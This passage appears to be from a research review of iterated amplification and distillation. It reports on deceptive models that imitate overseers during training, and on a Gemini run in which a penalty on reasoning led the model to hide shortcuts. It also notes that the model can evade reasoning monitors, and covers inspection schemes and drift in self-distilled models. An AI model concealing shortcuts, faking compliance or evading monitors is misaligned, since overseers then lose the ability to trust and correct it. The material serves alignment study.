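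But he thought exact imitation would be harder than outperforming the person. Playing Go so much like a historical master that scholars can't tell the difference takes more skill than beating that master. He argued that an AI that could faithfully imitate even a person of below-average intelligence for a day would already be powerful enough to be dangerous. The developers would need a way to make that AI imitate honestly before the first round, so the base case assumes a solution to much of the original problem.

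Inexact imitation takes less compute, but it isn't obviously safe. A copy that behaves just like the person but is slightly less intelligent may be safe, but one that only resembles the person closely enough to fool a human examiner could differ in any way the examiner can't detect.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was unrealistic, but said he wasn't relying on it. He hoped to train imperfect copies that might "mess up all over the place" but would never optimise for anything harmful. For this to work, a smarter overseer must be able to see enough of the model's thinking to recognise harmful side effects, which is the problem of informed oversight. Developers also need techniques for finding situations in which a model would behave badly, or for showing that there are none. Christiano said that if someone convinced him either was impossible, he would largely consider his approach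 doomed. He had already become pessimistic about another option, training many predictors and using their disagreements to expose dishonest ones. Yudkowsky worried that this would make the system a million times slower, and Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown would be almost fatal.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, defend the distillation premise more simply, saying that IDA ensures alignment because everything the stronger AI can do originates from human supervision. Their own analysis contradicts this, since they list dangerous generalisation as a way IDA can fail and note that a neural network may behave differently outside the situations it was trained on. Their summary table lists IDA as not prone to deception or to collusion between AI systems, but they say in the text that copies working on different subtasks may be prone to both.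 They also assume that IDA builds up a model's abilities without pre-training. A language model learns a great deal in pre-training, before any overseer is involved, so much of what it can do doesn't come from H.

### When the overseer supplies a reward

Wei Dai's main doubt about the induction concerns approval-based amplification, where M[n+1] learns to earn high ratings from Amp(M[n]). Dai pointed out that training might exploit flaws in the overseer's judgement even if the model doesn't intend to deceive. Training tries many variations and keeps whatever scores well, so it might reinforce a line of thought about an unrelated subject that happens to trigger such a flaw. The usual worry is deliberate deception, which Christiano hoped would be caught by an overseer who was smarter than the model and could see its reasoning. In the case Dai described, the model would have no hostile intention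 for the overseer to find.

The distillation premise can therefore fail even if Amp(M[n]) is perfectly well-meaning. The overseer must also have no flaw that the training process can find, and that process uses a great deal of computing power to search.

Hubinger took the objection seriously and suggested inspecting the model throughout training. If training changes the model slowly, the amplified version of a slightly earlier model should be able to notice an attack as it develops. Developers could then return to the last saved version that passed inspection and retrain from there. For the earliest models, a human with good tools for interpreting networks would do most of the inspection. An overseer could reject any model it was unsure about, so only confident mistakes would be dangerous.

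Dai wasn't convinced that training would always be so gradual. Better algorithms might predict where a series of small changes was heading and jump straight there. IDA needs such advances to stay competitive, so it can't assume they won't happen. In the early rounds, when the model and overseer are both weak, even a moderately clever training process might outwit them. Hubinger also had not yet explained what inspecting a model would involve, which he called the hard part and "a very open question".

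Dai and Hubinger disagreed less than this suggests. Dai was much more optimistic about a version in which the model learns its answers by imitation and the overseer uses rewards only to keep the model's reasoning transparent. Hubinger had that version in mind, and was more sceptical than Christiano about also using rewards to train the answers. Both saw the induction as stronger for imitative amplification, although that is the form to which Yudkowsky's objection applies.

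#### Learning corrigibility in pieces

Dai also doubted that H could pass on corrigibility in the first place. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* compares teaching corrigibility to translation, which gets worse when people see only fragments. Similarly, teaching through very small tasks might lose the understanding behind corrigible behaviour. Larger tasks may preserve that understanding, but the model could then learn it from a corrupted H. Christiano awarded the post and the surrounding discussion $5,000 in *Prize for probable problems*, the contest for objections to his approach.

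A commenter argued that alignment depends on what an agent does in extreme situations, which are hard to test, so even the first round might lose alignment. Christiano replied that the model only has to remain corrigible in those situations. This requires corrigibility to be a meaningful property that is easy enough to learn, which he thought probable but far from certain. It also requires developers to be able to prevent catastrophic failures in unfamiliar situations, about which he was even less confident.

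### Chains of weaker overseers

The closest quantitative test of the induction is *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* by Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025). They treat oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system that tries to get past it, and measure how the result depends on the two models' general ability. They then consider a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the final system is 400 Elo points above the first overseer. In an ordinary contest, a player with that lead wins about ten times out of eleven.

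| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of finding hidden enemies | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, finding a hidden vulnerability | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the gap widens. They come from curves fitted to the individual games, not from training a chain of models.

More links don't always help. Suppose the overseer has a built-in advantage worth a points, perhaps because checking is easier than cheating. If n equal steps cover a total gap of G points and the contests are independent, the chance that every step succeeds is

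[1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − a)/400))]ⁿ

With G and a both at 400, one step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58%, three steps 56% and ten steps 31%. Smaller gaps make each contest easier, but every extra step is another chance to fail. Without any advantage, two steps are worse than one. Engels and colleagues likewise look for the best number of levels. This differs from the hope that small enough steps will make the induction safe.

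These rates do not estimate how often IDA would fail. IDA's overseer is a group of copies working with a human, which should be stronger than any single model in the group. The stronger system in these games is also always an opponent, whereas in IDA a well-meaning overseer has trained it, so the rates are better evidence about how much protection the overseer offers if that training goes wrong. The chain also leaves out the correction that Christiano's basin would provide, because one failed step ruins everything after it.

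### A claimed proof that certificates do not compose

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no induction of this kind can give a lasting guarantee. Even if someone could certify each version of a changing system as safe, the chain of certificates "never composes into a single certificate of persistence". The paper lists iterated amplification among the schemes that can't avoid this problem.

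The central theorem concerns a rule, Φ, that turns one program into the next. It assumes that the result depends only on what the old program does, not on how it is written, and that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe. It also assumes that a program that never gives output is unsafe and remains so after the update. Under these conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether Φ will leave its safety status unchanged. This follows from Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide a non-trivial question about behaviour for every program.

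IDA needs an argument about one sequence of models, which people design, rather than an algorithm that works for every possible program. To illustrate the difference, call a program safe if it gives an answer for every whole number. Let Φ add 2 to each of a program's answers if its answer for 0 is even, and erase all its answers otherwise.

The program that returns y + 1 is safe, but Φ erases its answers, so the theorem applies. If we start instead with the program that returns y, its successors return y + 2, y + 4, y + 6 and so on. They never stop changing, yet all of them are safe, because the answer for 0 is always even. This example contradicts Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, and the theorem doesn't imply that conclusion.

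The proof in the example is itself an induction, in which the answer stays even from step to step. In IDA, corrigibility would have to carry over from round to round in the same way. Nobody has defined it precisely enough for a proof, but the theorem doesn't show that a proof is impossible.

A further theorem states that however many supervisors people add, the one at the top has no certificate, because an AI powerful enough to check another needs checking itself. The proof assumes that every supervisor keeps modifying itself under a rule that can make it unsafe. But in IDA, developers can freeze M[n] while it helps to train M[n+1], and the chain starts with a human trusted without a mathematical certificate. That trust could be misplaced, so IDA gives no unconditional guarantee. Christiano did not claim one, and wrote in 2017 that existing methods were reasonably likely to solve the problem,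 "though not knowably".

The paper's result about finite tests does apply to IDA. If an overseer approves a model after checking a limited number of its answers and finding them all good, some possible model will pass and still behave badly on other inputs. Real models accept a finite number of inputs, but there are far too many to check. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts just ten tokens long. The proof constructs the bad model deliberately, so it doesn't show that training would ever produce one. It also doesn't cover an overseer who can inspect the model's internal workings as well as its answers.

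## Hidden misalignment and drift introduced by distillation

Even if every answer from the amplified overseer is correct and well-meant, the next model can still fail at inner alignment, because training rewards it for giving the same answers, whatever objective produces them.

Let D be the set of training questions. Perfect distillation on D means

M[n+1](Q) = Amp(M[n])(Q) for every Q in D

Very different models can meet this condition. One tries to answer as the overseer would. Another follows a rule that happens to give the same answers on D, like the maze agent that learned to go to red things instead of doors. A deceptive model has a different goal, detects that it is in training and copies the overseer to avoid being changed. A wider range of questions will probably expose the mistaken rule eventually, but a deceptive model will answer those questions well too.

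Training can also change traits unrelated to D. A model that learns to divide up engineering problems might become more prone to flattery, or more willing to help with crimes, without anyone testing for it. Such changes matter more in IDA than in a single training run, because M[n+1] then helps H produce the next model's training answers.

### Inspecting each new model

Hubinger analyses two ways for the amplified overseer to look for these failures. In the first, intermittent oversight, training by imitation goes ahead as usual, but each model has to pass an inspection before it becomes the next helper:

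1. H and copies of M[n] supply training answers for M[n+1], while M[n] itself stays frozen.
2. Before M[n+1] replaces M[n], H and copies of M[n] study its internal workings and search for inputs that make it misbehave.
3. If they find nothing serious, M[n+1] becomes the new helper. Otherwise the developers fix the problem or try a different approach.

Checking a limited number of the model's ordinary answers would not be enough, particularly as a deceptive model may deliberately avoid misbehaving in tests.

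Hubinger claims that this arrangement guarantees an overseer at least as strong as anything the model has learned to imitate. The guarantee holds because the inspectors are the same group that supplied the answers. But the distilled model, M[n+1], may be stronger than the group it imitates. If it can do in one call what took the group ten, it might do more than the group with the same computing power. Hubinger thinks IDA needs this kind of compression to be competitive, so successful distillation can weaken the overseer's advantage. Even a stronger overseer could miss a hidden motive if motives are easier to hide than to find, which depends on the tools available for inspecting networks.

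A model that has just become deceptive may not yet be good at hiding it, so inspections have to be frequent enough to catch it early. Models also have to be able to pass these inspections, because the loop stops if training naturally produces networks that nobody can understand well enough to approve.

If a model fails inspection, developers might retrain until one passes, but this also selects for models that fool the inspectors. If every run produces a deceptive model and the inspection misses 5% of them, one will pass after about 20 runs on average.

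### Looking for myopia

Detecting deception directly may be too hard, so Hubinger suggests checking for myopia, a simpler property that rules it out. A myopic model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as how close the answer is to what HCH would say, rather than for the answer's consequences. A deceptive model behaves well now to get something later, so a model has to stop being myopic before it can become deceptive. An overseer who notices the loss of myopia can act before the model has a reason to hide anything.

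Myopia can matter even if M has no hostile goal. M learns to imitate a human, H, who reads M's own answers. If M were optimizing to lower its future training loss, which a myopic model would not do, it could give H simple, uninformative answers to make H's conclusions easier to predict. The loss would then fall while the group became worse at its job.

A myopic model can still produce long-term plans, such as a ten-year plan for a railway, because HCH would produce them if asked. Myopia therefore gives no protection if HCH would write a harmful plan. Myopia may also be hard to verify, since a model that imitates people who plan must represent their planning, and an inspector would have to distinguish this from the model's own planning. One commenter expected myopia to reduce a model's ability too much and preferred to check that the model penalises itself for becoming better able to achieve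 its objective.

### Training on the overseer's verdict

Intermittent oversight may find a problem only after it has had time to develop. In Hubinger's second method, relaxed adversarial training, the overseer's concerns are part of the training objective throughout:

loss = distance(M, Amp(M)) + λ · (probability of catastrophe, as estimated by Amp(M))

Here λ sets the importance of the second term.

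In ordinary adversarial training, testers search for inputs on which a model misbehaves and then train it to behave well on them. This fails if they can't produce the right input. Suppose a model M cooperates until it reads the two prime factors of a particular 600-digit number, which would show it that it was no longer in a test. Testers can't include the factors because nobody knows them. Relaxed adversarial training requires only a description of the dangerous inputs, such as "any text that contains the factors". The overseer uses M's internal workings to estimate what M would do on such inputs. The penalty is roughly the probability that such an input occurs, multiplied by the probability that M would then behave unacceptably.

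Hubinger's post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* uses a standard from Christiano, who thought people could be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. This standard allows ordinary mistakes but no unacceptable behavior.

The claimed guarantee requires a model that both imitates HCH perfectly and convinces the overseer that it is safe. Such a model minimises both the imitation loss and the penalty, so adding the penalty doesn't change the limit of training. If a faithful imitation of HCH looks dangerous to the overseer, training has to accept either a less accurate imitation or a higher penalty.

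The penalty is attractive mainly because it could push the model away from deception from the start, so nobody would have to uncover a deceptive model afterwards. It could also help with competitiveness, because training makes the model more likely to pass the check. But the overseer has to make many more judgements than if it inspected the model only between rounds.

#### The fear of teaching concealment

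A commenter objected that training on the check could produce a model that only appears to pass it, making its bad behaviour harder to detect. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns. This could happen even if the model doesn't intend to hide anything, as in Wei Dai's objection to training on ratings.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose 10% of training runs produce a deceptive model and the check detects 95% of them. If the developers discard every model that fails, about 0.6% of the models that pass are deceptive. Suppose instead that the developers train the failing models until they pass, which makes half of them honest and teaches the other half to hide their deception. About 5% of the resulting models are then deceptive, and the check can't identify any of them.

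This example assumes that the extra training starts after deception has appeared. Hubinger hopes that starting it earlier would prevent deception, particularly if the overseer enforces a simple property such as myopia. He leaves open whether training on the check would make models more or less transparent.

The risk is greater in approval-based amplification, where M already earns rewards for convincing H. Hubinger thinks this could make M more likely to deceive H, withhold facts during an inspection or develop internal workings that are hard to read. But he adds that a model trained to be useful to H might also make H a better inspector.

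### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26% over the run. If that means 26% more shortcuts, for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. The number the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. In a similar run without the accidental penalty on the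 reasoning, the model continued to mention shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention them less often.

The penalty therefore made the model's reasoning less informative without improving its behaviour. Critics of relaxed adversarial training fear this result, but Google's penalty applied to visible text, whereas Hubinger's would depend on an amplified overseer's estimate of what the model might do, based partly on its internal workings. An overseer who inspects those workings may be harder to satisfy with superficial changes, though the experiment can't show how much harder. It also doesn't show that the model deliberately hid its shortcuts, since training could have favoured reasoning that didn't mention them.

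Google tries to avoid this kind of pressure in its real training. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi quotes the company's policy of not training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Google still uses what the monitors find to repair flaws in its training environments, which is closer to intermittent oversight than to relaxed adversarial training. But keeping a monitor out of training does not make it reliable. According to thezvi's summary of the report, Gemini 4 Argon can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, although doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks.

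### Traits that travel through unrelated data

Distillation can also pass on a trait through data in which nobody could see it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues had a teacher model with a particular trait, such as a liking for owls, produce data with no apparent connection to that trait, such as sequences of numbers. A student model trained on the data picked up the trait. Misalignment could spread in the same way, but the effect depended on the teacher and student having the same underlying model.

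Some simple mathematics suggests why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change Δ, which gave the teacher its trait. Let J describe how small changes in the weights affect the model's outputs on the training data. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, that step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. Its overlap with Δ is

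Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

This can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher and usually moves towards it, whatever the data are about. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general result.

IDA often meets the condition, because M[n+1] may start with the same weights as the model that helped write its training answers. If M[n] has acquired an unwanted trait, M[n+1] might still pick it up even if an overseer removes every suspicious answer. Human-written text should dilute the effect, but in the 2018 design H′ and X generated most of the answers. Starting each round from a different underlying model should prevent this hidden transmission, but not the spread of traits that are visible in the answers.

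### Repeated copying mostly doesn't amplify traits

A trait that passes from model to model is less worrying if it doesn't grow stronger. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving models one of seven traits and then training each new model on its predecessor's output. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect.) The traits included sycophancy, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism and a tendency to give risky financial advice. Another model scored each trait out of 100, and Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if the score in round four or later was at least 15 points above the first trained model's.

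| What the models trained on | Starting point of each round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answers | Initial model | Traits mostly faded or stayed level |
| Documents | Initial model | Amplification in 12 of 270 runs |
| Documents | Previous model | No clear amplification |
| Preferences between answers | Initial model | Little or no amplification |
| Preferences between answers | Previous model | Reliable amplification |

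Roe and colleagues found that, with enough training data, a trait could survive 20 rounds of copying chat answers without becoming stronger. The few cases of amplification were fragile. In one, superstitious optimism grew when they introduced it with 24 examples but almost disappeared when they used 26. They repeated experiments that had shown amplification, changing only the random choices made in training. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs that kept the same first model, but in only one of 170 when they retrained that model too.

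Amplification also usually made the copied models less coherent. One became so optimistic that it answered mostly with strings of lucky emojis, which users would notice at once.

Preference training was more dangerous. In each round, it used pairs of answers to the same question, one from the latest model and one from the initial model, and always treated the latest model's answer as better. This represents users who consistently prefer newer models. The method, direct preference optimisation, trains a model M to increase

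log [M(a) / M₀(a)] − log [M(b) / M₀(b)]

where a is the preferred answer, b is the rejected one, and M₀ is the model at the start of the round. M learns to make a more likely and b less likely, relative to M₀. If the latest model is slightly more superstitious than the initial one, this pushes M further in the same direction.

Suppose the trait is now a distance d from its original level, and each round of preference training adds 0.2d. If the next round starts from the latest model, the distance grows to 1.2d, and after ten rounds it is about six times as large as at first. If the next round starts from the initial model, the distance is only 0.2d. This simplification fits what Roe and colleagues found when they compared the two starting points. In terms of the earlier model of corrigibility errors, continual preference training made c greater than 1.

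Superstitious optimism and a mystical, gushing tone increased strongly, contempt for humanity increased moderately, and the tendency to give bad financial advice hardly increased at all. The models generally stayed more coherent than the copied ones, although their sentences became very short in some runs. Roe and colleagues consider this the most concerning of their results, because a model could become much more biased and still seem to work.

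### Safe models that became less safe

In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) started with ordinary safe models and gave them no bad trait to pass on. They used self-distillation, training each model to predict what it would have said if given some extra text. The extra text was harmless, and the model's initial answers to the training questions were all refusals or safe replies. After each update, the new model became the teacher for the next update.

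The main experiments used two models with 14 billion parameters each, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The table shows how often the models complied with the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, which the researchers did not use in training. Where the researchers tested two versions of the method, the table gives the larger effect.

| Stage or type of training | Phi-4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
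| Before training | 26% | 31% |
| Harmful questions, with a fixed harmless remark | 94% | 97% |
| Harmful questions, with comments from a friendly simulated user | Not tested | 64% |
| Specially selected harmless questions | 70% | 83% |

The simulated user accepted refusals and never asked the model to comply. The weaker version of the method raised compliance less, to between 47% and 73% in the results reported with a fixed remark. Scores also rose on a second safety test, StrongREJECT, but often by less, and not every increase was significant.

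The training set had 20 questions. The models tested with a fixed harmless remark went through it three to six times in the stronger version of the method and 20 to 50 times in the weaker one. Since the teacher changed after every question, this amounts to 60 to 1,000 small rounds.

Larger models changed more. Among six Qwen3 models, the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) became slightly safer, while compliance in the largest (32 billion) rose by 64 percentage points.

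Several controls help to identify the cause:

- When the extra text discouraged the model from helping, compliance fell or stayed about the same.
- Ordinary fine-tuning on the initial model's own safe answers made the models slightly safer.
- Keeping the initial model as the teacher throughout also prevented the increase.
- Random harmless questions did not make the models unsafe by themselves. Mixing them with harmful ones gave little protection, as compliance still rose in 11 of 12 tests.

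Scores on school mathematics and on following instructions did not fall, so developers who tested only for ability would have missed the change.

These figures come from near the worst point in each run. Abdel Sadek and colleagues excluded models that produced too much nonsense, then chose the stage of training with the highest harm scores on a separate set of questions. Longer training eventually made the models incoherent. The tests measure how readily the models answer harmful requests, which is open misbehaviour, and do not show that the models had acquired hidden goals.

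#### How a small push can accumulate

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the harmless text slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, and that repetition increases this change. The trained models differed from the originals mainly in those first words, which fits earlier evidence that safety training affects little beyond the start of an answer.

For example, suppose a model starts a compliant answer 0.1% of the time, and the extra text raises the log-odds of doing so by 0.1. A student that learns from a frozen teacher reaches 0.11% and stops there. If each student instead becomes the next teacher and the text has the same effect every round, the log-odds rise by 0.1 each time, and after 69 rounds the model starts a compliant answer about half the time. Real models won't follow this rule exactly, but a change too small to notice in one round could become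 large in this way.

The explanation is still tentative and leaves open which harmless texts will cause the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call for more systematic work on the cause.

### Why the two results differ

The two studies seem to disagree, since one found that repeated copying is mostly harmless and the other that safe models quickly became unsafe. But they trained each model towards different targets:

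| Procedure | What M[n+1] learns to match |
|---|---|
| Copying in Roe and colleagues' study | M[n] |
| Self-distillation in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' study | M[n] with extra text in view |
| Imitative amplification | H working with M[n] |

When a model learns only to copy its predecessor, nothing systematically pushes its behaviour in one direction. Copying loses some information, so a trait tends to fade or stay the same. But if the teacher has extra text in its context, it always behaves a little differently from the student. Once the student matches the teacher, it becomes the new teacher, and the text changes its behaviour again, giving the next student a new target.

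The controls in both studies support this explanation. Freezing the teacher prevented the drift towards harmful answers, and training the same model repeatedly on its own documents produced no clear amplification. Drift therefore seems to need both a push in every round and a way for its effects to accumulate. Continual preference training has both, because it always rewards the difference between the latest model and the initial one.

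Other differences could also matter. Roe and colleagues tracked traits they had deliberately introduced, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues weakened refusals that developers had already trained into the models. The two groups also scored and selected results differently. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of target with the same models, traits and questions.

Neither study tests IDA, because no human helped produce the answers and the models didn't split problems or otherwise become better at solving them. Roe and colleagues used small datasets and judged each trait with only 12 questions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether safety also erodes when self-distillation teaches a useful skill, which is the case closest to IDA.

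IDA does resemble their experiment in one important way, because the model improves only if the target keeps moving ahead of it. If working with H also makes M's answers slightly more flattering or less cautious in every round, that change could accumulate along with the gains in ability. H might notice and correct it, but automatic loops without H would need some other check.

An inspection between rounds should catch a change as large as the one in Phi-4 or Qwen3 if the inspectors test for harmful behaviour directly. They would have to compare each new model with the original as well as with its predecessor, because if they accepted an increase of two percentage points per round, compliance could rise from 31% to 97% in 33 rounds without any model failing an inspection. The helpers that carry out the inspections would also change between rounds.

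Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another, because starting again from the initial model removed most of the amplification. Imitative amplification could likewise train a fresh copy of the initial model on the latest group's answers in every round. This would prevent unwanted changes in the weights from carrying over directly, but the new model would have to relearn everything and could still pick up bad traits from the answers.
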